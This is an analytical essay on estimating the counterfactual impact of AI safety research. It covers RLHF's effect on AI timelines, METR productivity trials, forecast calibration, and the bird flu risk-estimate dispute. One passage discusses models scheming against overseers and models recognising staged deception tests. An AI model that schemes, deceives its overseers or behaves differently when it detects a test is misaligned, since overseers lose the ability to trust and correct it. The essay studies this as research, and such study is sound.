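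**Outsiders can improve it.** Oesterheld says that prompting alone often makes models much better at narrow philosophical tasks. While working on decision theory, he sometimes saw older Claude models give absurd reasons, such as that 0 is greater than 1. He does not remember them doing this in mathematics. If a model already has a skill but fails to use it in an unfamiliar setting, a few examples might fix the problem. But scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to begin reaching the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027, so an outside project has to produce more improvement than would have happened anyway. A fair test would have a small team train an existing model on some topics, measure it on others, and compare the gain with the gain from the company's next release.

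Critics think that poor judgement on messy questions holds models back in both alignment and capabilities research, since inventing a new model design also requires reasoning without a known answer. Oesterheld thinks the overlap is smaller, especially for moral philosophy, where questions can't be reduced to predictions about the world. The index slightly supports his view, because Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other tests but not on this one. A stronger test would train one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then give both the same AI research tasks. If the first copy did clearly better, the critics would be right that training on philosophical arguments also improves AI research ability.

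That experiment would not establish whether a new training technique raises AI capability. Other people can apply a technique to other subjects, so a method that improved only philosophy in one laboratory might improve AI research in another. Oesterheld agrees that techniques tend to generalise and prefers less inventive work, such as recording philosophers' discussions as training data or writing instructions for AI graders. One critic says they would change their mind if they saw convincing examples of a narrow skill improving without a more general method behind it. Researchers could look for such examples by applying each new technique to programming and AI research before publishing it.

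Companies' heavy spending supports the claim that they have already found the easy ways to improve general capability, but the history of chain-of-thought prompting counts against it. The acceleration in OpenAI's loss shows that large gains remained in 2026, though not that they were easy or that an outsider could have found them. An auditor with access to several companies could check how often the companies already had a technique when an outside safety researcher proposed it. If they nearly always did, the concern about safety work raising general capability would mostly disappear.

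Critics also question the benefit, arguing that people can hand alignment research to an AI system only if they trust it, and that lack of trust is a bigger obstacle than lack of skill. Oesterheld answers that current models are aligned well enough for more skill to be useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 helps with experimental alignment work much more than Opus 4.1 did. Researchers could measure the benefit by randomly assigning teams either the specially trained model or the ordinary one, then having experts judge the results without knowing which model each team used.

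Measures of general capability would not show whether training a model in conceptual reasoning makes it more likely to scheme, or secretly work toward its own goals, which may be the training's greatest danger. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of why they don't scheme. Supporters of the training quoted in the post agree that scheming is a much more important downside than faster AI progress, but they expect the training to speed up safety research more than scheming, while williawa expects the opposite. Researchers could give the training to one of two copies of a slightly misaligned model and compare how often each deceives its overseers in staged tests. More deception in the trained copy would support williawa's view, but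 less would be harder to interpret, because a model that reasons better may also be better at recognising a staged test.

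## How accurate past estimates of counterfactual impact have been

Most estimates of counterfactual impact can't be checked for accuracy, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. If a funder predicts that a safety paper will bring dangerous AI forward by a week, there will be no way to tell later whether the true figure was a day or a month. No one appears to have published an accuracy check on a set of estimates of how much projects speed up safety compared with capability.

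Vague wording also makes past forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, made one of the few relevant predictions in AI safety. In a 2021 online discussion with Christiano, she said she expected safety researchers to speed up AI quite a lot. A participant in a 2026 forum discussion thought her prediction had aged well but gave no figure for the speed-up that could be used to score it.

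The best substitutes are experiments with comparison groups and forecasts of events that people could later observe. Within AI safety, RLHF is the case people have debated in most detail.

### How much RLHF sped up AI

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on RLHF and early language model training. He guessed that it sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days, but he called them wild guesses. He argued that RLHF still mattered little to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody else would be more certain to develop it.

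ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and a critic who replied to the post thought RLHF was the main reason for its success. The critic estimated that ChatGPT would add about $10 billion to investment in AI, and checked that figure as follows:

- Total AI investment in 2023 was somewhere between $200 billion and $500 billion.
- Investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year, and half of that variation depends on which products succeed. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
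- ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of this amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

The critic also thought this money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does, and concluded that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he understood how broadly the critic defined investment, but he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by only 1 to 4 weeks.

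The critic's 16 weeks and Christiano's few days aren't comparable, because the first figure is for a product launch and the second is for one person's work. For the launch alone, the midpoints of their ranges differ by a factor of about five. They disagree more about RLHF's share. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought the launch would have gone much the same if OpenAI had instead trained the model on examples of good conversations, which would make RLHF's share close to zero.

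In OpenAI's 2022 paper on RLHF, raters preferred the RLHF model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. That fell to about 71 percent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, so a simple substitute for RLHF closed part of the gap. For ChatGPT, the most important comparison is between RLHF and the best substitute a company could have built by late 2022, but nobody ran that experiment.

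Microsoft may have come close to running this experiment by accident. In February 2023 it released a chatbot for Bing that called itself Sydney and became hostile to some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and the critic took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. This is only one case, and the training method is unknown, so it supports the critic only weakly.

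Whether other companies would have developed RLHF is also hard to judge. The critic said that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other company focused on capability that had built its own RLHF system. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. Sparrow's team included Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on applying RLHF to language models. Rivals could therefore copy the method within a few years, but they did so mostly through people who had worked on it at OpenAI, which is weak evidence of how soon people without that experience would have invented it.

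*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives a reason to expect a long wait before someone else finds the same idea. Markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete to find them. Before ChatGPT, few machine learning researchers worked at the frontier, and they were under little commercial pressure. If so, replaceability has increased since then, and a similar leak would do less harm today than in 2020.

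Later events support the critic's view of how much ChatGPT mattered. By one bank's estimate, it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer application. The critic had not expected this and raised the estimate of its impact by half. It is still unclear how much of that success depended on RLHF, or how long a substitute would have taken. Estimates of RLHF's effect on timelines from a few days to a couple of months therefore remain defensible.

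Some of the estimates of the project's benefits were easier to check, and they were too optimistic. Christiano worked on RLHF partly to prepare for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. He planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more advanced method by the end of that year. Both schedules were too short by a factor of about 2.5. He also expected the follow-up methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. He considers this the best argument that the project had little benefit, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

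### Whether to count the founding of AI companies

Christiano sees a stronger case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train large language models. He thinks they sped up AI mainly by recognising sooner than others that it was worth spending heavily on larger models, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they meant to advance capability, so this was not a side effect of safety research, and his three-number formula doesn't cover it.

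In the 2026 forum discussion, one participant argued that any estimate of the safety community's effect is badly wrong if it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies produced a very large share of the past decade's progress in AI capabilities, and both had close ties to safety researchers from the start.

The size of the correction depends on how much of the companies' progress would have happened without them. Suppose the side effects of safety research supplied 1 percent of a decade's progress, and companies that safety-minded people helped to found supplied 50 percent. If a fifth of the companies' progress would not have happened without them, founding them added another 10 percent of the decade's progress. With Christiano's *C* of 10, the harm rises from 10 percent of the benefit to 110 percent. If only a fiftieth would not have happened, the harm is 20 percent of the benefit.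 A complete calculation would also credit the founders with their companies' safety research.

Defenders of the lower estimates reply that conditions have changed. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote about AGI in 2008, few people took it seriously, so he made up a large part of the discussion and could greatly influence it. Now the leading companies and many ordinary researchers take AGI seriously, so one more person joining the field through the safety community adds much less. The critic answers that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still do more to drive progress. As evidence, the critic says that Anthropic's staff took AI improving itself more seriously than their rivals did, and that this helped the company catch up from far behind.

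The argument about founding companies is a good reason to distrust a favourable judgment of the safety community's overall record. It has little bearing on an ordinary research grant today, but it would matter for a programme that trains ambitious people who might start the next company.

### Experiments with a comparison group

If the question is narrow enough, a randomised trial can estimate the counterfactual. It assigns people or tasks to two conditions by chance, so the results from one group show roughly what would have happened to the other group under the same condition. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested how AI tools affected programmers' speed.

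Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025. The tasks took about two hours on average.

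The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but it increased their time by 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39 percent reduction and machine learning experts a 38 percent reduction. Even after doing the tasks, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

The slowdown may not apply to newer models or to other programmers, since these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had high standards for new code. METR (2025) considered the poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The poor estimates are also more relevant to judging research projects. The developers knew the tasks and used the tools themselves, yet they mistook a slowdown measured in minutes for a speedup, whereas someone estimating a capabilities externality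 has to predict a paper's effect on a whole industry.

METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, working with 57 developers on more than 800 tasks starting in August 2025 (METR, 2026). AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent among the 10 developers who had taken part before (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by an estimated 4 percent among the 47 new developers (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). Both results are compatible with no effect.

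METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without it. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The more useful people find a tool, the harder it is to recruit a comparison group, so this kind of evidence may be least available when a tool's effect is largest.

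Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The gap makes sense if AI leads people to do extra tasks that are quick but unimportant. It suggests that a safety tool could help capabilities researchers finish tasks much faster without speeding up progress nearly as much.

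METR had reason to think some of these answers were too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

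A newer design has no group working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models on one task, so it cannot show how much either one adds compared with working alone.

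Estimates for an entire company are much less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the increase to help from AI. But that figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the tests are analysed. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase across that range, it has added between 8 and 152 percent to the previous pace. METR had seen internal data and interviewed staff, which an outside funder judging a safety project could rarely do.

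Few outsiders can check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Concern about capabilities externalities therefore makes them harder to measure.

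### Forecasts of costs, grants and research quality

Other records compare forecasts with directly observable outcomes, so they do not test estimates of what would have happened without the project. But an estimator who cannot predict what a project will produce has little chance of predicting the difference it will make.

The largest such record comes from public works. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester examined 2,062 projects, including roads, railways, dams and power plants. On average, the projects cost 39 percent more than forecast and delivered 6 percent less benefit. At those averages, a project with a forecast benefit of 1.5 times its cost would only break even. Rail projects cost 40 percent more than forecast and delivered 34 percent less benefit, so a forecast benefit of twice the cost would fall to about 0.9 times the cost. Railway planners make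 these errors even though they have many earlier railways to learn from, so there is no obvious reason to expect smaller errors from people who assess AI research.

Grant-makers' forecasts are more directly relevant. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, asks staff to attach predictions to their grants, such as a 70 percent chance that a grantee will hire enough people within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have received for saying "50 percent" every time.

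The staff's stated probabilities were mostly about right on average, but the staff were not good at telling which events would happen. Prieto notes that most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, so more effort might improve them. Events that staff gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight such scored predictions. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, which may have made them look more accurate than they were.

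GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* describes a similar exercise for global health. Of 660 forecasts that staff made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. Staff gave probabilities that were slightly too high for outcomes they thought likely and slightly too low for those they thought unlikely. For example, outcomes they gave an average probability of 17 percent happened 25 percent of the time. Staff and grantees also often expected work to finish sooner than it did.

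Most of these forecasts were about hiring, renewals and other milestones, which a grant-maker can verify without knowing the grant's net effect. GiveWell also made a forecast more closely related to impact. It gave a 60 percent chance that, by April 2023, its best estimate would be that a water treatment programme was at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. GiveWell had too little new data by then to update its estimate, so it could not score the forecast. Even a score would only have compared one GiveWell estimate with a later one.

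Reviewers' scores for research proposals are another kind of forecast. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with later results for more than 130,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for the applicants' earlier records, they found that projects scored one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer related patents. Reviewers could therefore judge a project's prospects better than the applicant's record alone would allow.

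Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in 2016 but left out projects with weak scores, which NIH seldom funds now. Among the remaining projects, scores predicted the most productive ones little better than chance. The two findings are compatible, because it is easier to separate good proposals from poor ones than to rank the good ones. Funders of safety research often have to choose among good proposals. Neither study could follow the proposals that NIH rejected. Citations also do not distinguish useful research from harmful research, since a paper that reveals a dangerous capability may be cited often.

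### Forecasts of AI progress

Converting a capability gain into weeks requires knowing how fast AI is progressing, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated this. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The first two forecasts in the table are his own. The others are from a forecasting panel, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and more than 1,000 published AI researchers.

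| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
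| When AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to examine. Several of the errors also arose because forecasters were unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so the errors are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

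Not all forecasts erred in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. But the scenario's revenue figure was too low. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

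Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. In a survey reported by Epoch AI, people predicted AI test scores for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent, and the best model scored 72.6 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

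Underestimating the pace of AI affects a differential-progress estimate in two opposing ways. It makes the estimate of harm too high because a given capability gain is worth fewer days than the analyst thought. But it may also make the estimate too low, since less time is left and each day is then worth more to people who are preparing.

### How often someone else would have made the discovery

Replaceability is the part of a counterfactual estimate with the most historical evidence. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 cases, and Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery is the normal pattern in science.

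Such lists show that many famous discoveries were replaceable, but not what share of all discoveries were, because nobody made a matching list of discoveries that only one person was close to making. The entries also vary in how similar the discoveries were and how far apart in time they came. A ten-year gap would matter a great deal for AI safety, even if it might not matter to a historian.

Surveys of scientists come closer to measuring how often someone else would have done the same project. In *Competition in Science* (1974), Warren Hagstrom reported that more than 60 percent of 1,718 academic scientists had been beaten to publication of a result at least once. That figure covers a scientist's career to date, so the risk per project is much lower. If a scientist has completed 20 projects and each runs the same risk, a 60 percent chance of being beaten at least once implies a risk of about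 4.5 percent per project. The true share of replaceable projects is higher, because this counts only cases in which the rival finished first.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein observed the races directly in *Scooped!* (2025). Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which keeps each one confidential until release. This let Hill and Stein find more than 1,500 cases in which two teams independently solved the same structure before either result became public. The losing teams were only about 2.5 percent less likely to publish, and their papers received about 20 percent fewer citations. In nearly all of these cases, the structure would have appeared only a little later if the winner had never started.

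This is the best evidence that a research result can be almost completely replaceable, but Hill and Stein selected cases in which a second team existed. A protein is also a well-defined target that rivals can pursue with standard methods. Improving a model's score on a test that every AI company reports is a similar problem, so a safety researcher who finds such an improvement has probably saved the companies little time.

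RLHF was much less replaceable when Christiano started researching it than when ChatGPT launched. He says that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so few of them were likely to be working on the same idea. By 2022 several companies could use the method and had a commercial reason to do so. An estimate that applies RLHF's replaceability in 2022 to the original project will therefore understate what the project changed.

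## Biases in explicit estimates, and the dispute over pathogen risk figures

After the bird flu experiments of 2011, scientists on both sides of the dispute estimated how likely such work was to start a pandemic. Their figures for one laboratory in one year differed by a factor of about 40 million, although both sides started from the same accident records.

### Two calculations from the same records

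Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended the 2014 US pause in funding for risky virus research with an illustrative calculation for work that makes deadly flu viruses spread more easily:

1. US laboratories handling dangerous agents reported four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
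2. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would set off global spread. The chance of a pandemic is then between 0.01 and 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.
3. A flu pandemic infects 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, and the new strain might kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected.

The product is an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The article puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but its own inputs give about 17 million, and only the larger number produces the low end of 2,000 expected deaths.

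Lipsitch and Inglesby said their figures might be too high, because most such laboratories take extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels.

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the 2011 experiments, replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that his Rotterdam laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once every 33 billion years. The table shows how much each of his changes lowers the estimate.

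| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four BSL3 infections was viral |
| Counts risk per worker, for 10 workers | 3.4 | The average laboratory in the records had 34 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | Studies of flu patients' contacts and of bird flu |
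| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Ferret experiments and judgement |

The first five changes lower the chance of an infection about 2,000-fold, and the other three lower the chance of spread 20,000-fold. Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) together contribute a factor of 100,000. Without them, the two sides' estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

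### Which figures hold up

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 for safer facilities arbitrary and said that Fouchier had no data for the 100-fold effect of quarantine. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

They also found a statistical mistake. Fouchier treated zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as a rate below one per 2,044. When nobody has observed an event in *n* trials, the usual upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, is 3/*n*. Here that is 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, hardly lower than the original 0.2 percent. Even this limit is too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories that worked only on bacteria.

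Many workers in the accident records had received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the data probably already reflect some of the benefit of vaccines and drugs, and dividing by that benefit counts part of it twice.

Multiplying the safeguards' effects also assumes that the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason. If nobody notices an infection, the worker gets no drugs and no quarantine. *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that a laboratory escape would go undetected 5 to 15 percent of the time. If 10 percent of escapes go undetected, even perfect quarantine can reduce spread only tenfold. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff thought dangerous material was harmless and sent it out of containment, where the original laboratory's safeguards could not protect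 people.

Fouchier's best point was that viruses adapted to ferrets may be less dangerous to people, but this also weakens the case for the experiments. If only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets would be dangerous in humans, the risk falls to a quarter, but three out of four natural strains that health officials flagged using the experiments would be harmless. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked a mutation that officials treated as a warning sign.

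Fouchier's figure is therefore far too low to be credible. The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also doubtful, because it assumes that the virus spreads between people as easily as pandemic flu does and still kills 60 percent of those it infects.

### What the Gryphon assessment added

The pause was meant to give time for an independent risk-benefit assessment. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for the assessment, and the firm's December 2015 draft was 1,001 pages long. The final version followed in April 2016.

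Gryphon compared altered viruses with natural ones, and its results were much more specific than either side's. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, reports that making bird flu more transmissible between people could greatly increase pandemic risk, but no other change to it would increase the risk from accidents. A flu strain that spread like a pandemic virus and killed at least 5 percent of patients would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. Other combinations of traits would be less dangerous than the natural 1918 virus.

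The assessment also covered deliberate acts, which the two earlier calculations left out. If someone stole a virus or an infected animal and secretly infected a member of the public, an outbreak would be much more likely than after an accident, because laboratories monitor and isolate their own staff. One such act every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all accidents combined.

NIH had asked for an absolute risk, but Gryphon could provide only relative ones. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explains that human error was the main source of risk and that almost nobody had measured it in laboratories. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Gryphon had to borrow error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The only measurements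 it found from biological workplaces came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians.

Lynn Klotz, a critic of the research, worked out an absolute figure anyway in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). He started from Gryphon's supposition that three infections had gone unreported in 2,000 laboratory-years of mostly seasonal flu research. He combined this with Gryphon's estimates that a SARS laboratory has 3 percent of a seasonal flu laboratory's infection risk and that 0.4 percent of infections lead to a pandemic. He assumed that a pandemic would infect a quarter of the world and kill 5 percent of those infected.

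| Source | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | 1 in 5.6 million | 16 |
| Fouchier | Below 1 in 33 billion | None given, but below 0.05 even with Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest death toll |

Klotz's figure is no more certain than the others, because nobody knows whether three infections went unreported. He also thought Gryphon's 0.4 percent might be 50 times too low, which would raise the toll to 820.

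### What the numbers achieved

At a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier told Lipsitch, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell, who reports the remark, doubted that any calculation would produce agreement, because the two sides disagreed about values and what counted as evidence. He also noted that expected death counts can hide a moral difference. A 0.1 percent chance of 999 deaths gives the same expected count as a 99.9 percent chance of one death.

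Still, the calculations made the disagreement much smaller and easier to investigate. Previously, each side could only assert that the laboratories were safe or unsafe. The calculations showed that the risk depended mainly on how often workers make mistakes, how often they notice an infection and how well quarantine works, all of which researchers can study. Ritterson and Casagrande asked for $5 million a year for that research, and for a national database of accidents and near misses like the one for aviation. The government's advisory board recommended the database, but the White House guidance that followed did not address the lack of data.

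Gryphon's comparisons could also improve a screening rule. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted its framework for potential pandemic pathogens. That framework targets roughly the combination of traits that Gryphon had identified as the most dangerous. The 2026 policy instead applies its seven outcomes to every agent, although Gryphon's results suggest that the same change can be dangerous in one virus and unimportant in another.

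Gryphon assessed the harm partly in numbers but described the benefits only in words, so the US government had no numerical estimate of the benefits to compare with the harm.

### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse affects anyone who picks the highest-scoring project, even if each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named it in 2006, proposed moving each estimate toward the average for similar projects:

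adjusted value = average + (estimate − average) × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of the projects' true values and *E* is the variance of the estimation error. Suppose the average project has a value of 0, *V* is 1 and *E* is 4. The fraction is then 1/5, so an estimate of +3 should shrink to +0.6.

If the errors and true values follow normal distributions, and a funder scores 20 such projects and picks the highest, the winning estimate will average about 4.2, but the winner's true value will average only about 0.8. The correction also raises the estimated chance that a project with an estimate of +3 is net harmful. That chance is about 7 percent when the funder considers only the estimation error, and 25 percent after the correction.

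Shrinking can change which project looks best, because rough estimates shrink more than careful ones. A project with an estimate of +1 and an error variance of 0.25 has an adjusted value of +0.8, which is higher than the adjusted value of the project with the rough estimate of +3.

The remedy depends on knowing the average, which nobody knows for AI safety projects. If the average project is harmful, with a value of −1, the estimate of +3 becomes −0.2 and the verdict reverses. Someone who shares Nielsen's fear about alignment work at the leading companies should therefore reject some projects that Christiano would fund, even if the two agree on every detail of those projects. A funder can at least state the average they assumed and report how low it would have to be to change the decision.

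### Errors in the model itself

A calculation may be wrong because of a mistaken theory, a missing pathway or a slip in the arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that this possibility can matter far more than the calculated risk when that risk is tiny. The full probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

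Suppose an argument puts a project's risk of disaster at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in 10,000 in that case, the possibility of a flaw contributes one in 10 million to the total risk, which is 100 times the stated figure. The stated figure is then mostly evidence that the risk is small if the argument is right. A flawed argument does not imply that disaster is likely, though, so the analyst still has to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed.

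Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier's model might be wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that it is badly wrong, and the true risk would then be at the bottom of their own range of estimates, the risk of a pandemic is about one in a million per laboratory-year. That is some 33,000 times his upper figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that his model is wrong. Checking the eight safeguards in his calculation could therefore change the estimate far more than adding a ninth, which would have almost no effect.

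A 1 percent chance that a model is flawed can make a very small risk estimate thousands of times larger, but it can reduce a large one by no more than 1 percent. This is a good reason to distrust extremely low estimates, although critics could misuse this argument by imagining a catastrophic flaw in any project they dislike.

The same correction applies to small capabilities externalities. Suppose a safety team estimates that its paper will bring dangerous AI forward by an hour. If there is a 1 percent chance that the team has overlooked a use that would bring it forward by a month, the expected effect is about eight hours. An independent group could reduce the uncertainty by making its own estimate without seeing the team's. If the two groups get similar answers with different methods, an error in one model is less likely to explain both. Agreement is less reassuring if both groups relied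 on the same accident records or few experts.

### Estimates by people with a stake

An analyst can reach a convenient answer by choosing which real data to use. The records cited in the bird flu dispute can support very different infection rates for a BSL3 laboratory with ten workers. Fouchier's count of viral infections per worker gives less than 0.014 percent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited NIH's infectious disease institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That gives about 10 percent a year for ten full-time workers, roughly 700 times as much. Either choice is defensible, and neither estimate includes any assumption about special safeguards.

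People also tend to check a calculation harder when they dislike the result. A researcher who finds that a cherished project is too dangerous will look for an overlooked safeguard, but may stop checking if the project looks safe. The search for corrections can therefore be one-sided even if each correction is reasonable.

In 2011 Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he was arguing that it was unlikely to spread as efficiently between humans as between ferrets, a view more favourable to his work. Lipsitch and Inglesby found this change suspicious, but it does not prove bias. They also had a position to defend, since they had already concluded that the risks of making bird flu more transmissible outweighed the benefits.

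They proposed that people without a personal stake should direct the assessment. This helps, but outsiders still need information from insiders. Only researchers knew about laboratory practices such as how often they infect ferrets, so Gryphon interviewed only researchers about them. NIH, which paid for the assessment, also funds the research. It would help if the two sides agreed on data sources, units and a range for each factor before anyone multiplies the factors. They could also say in advance which findings would change their minds.

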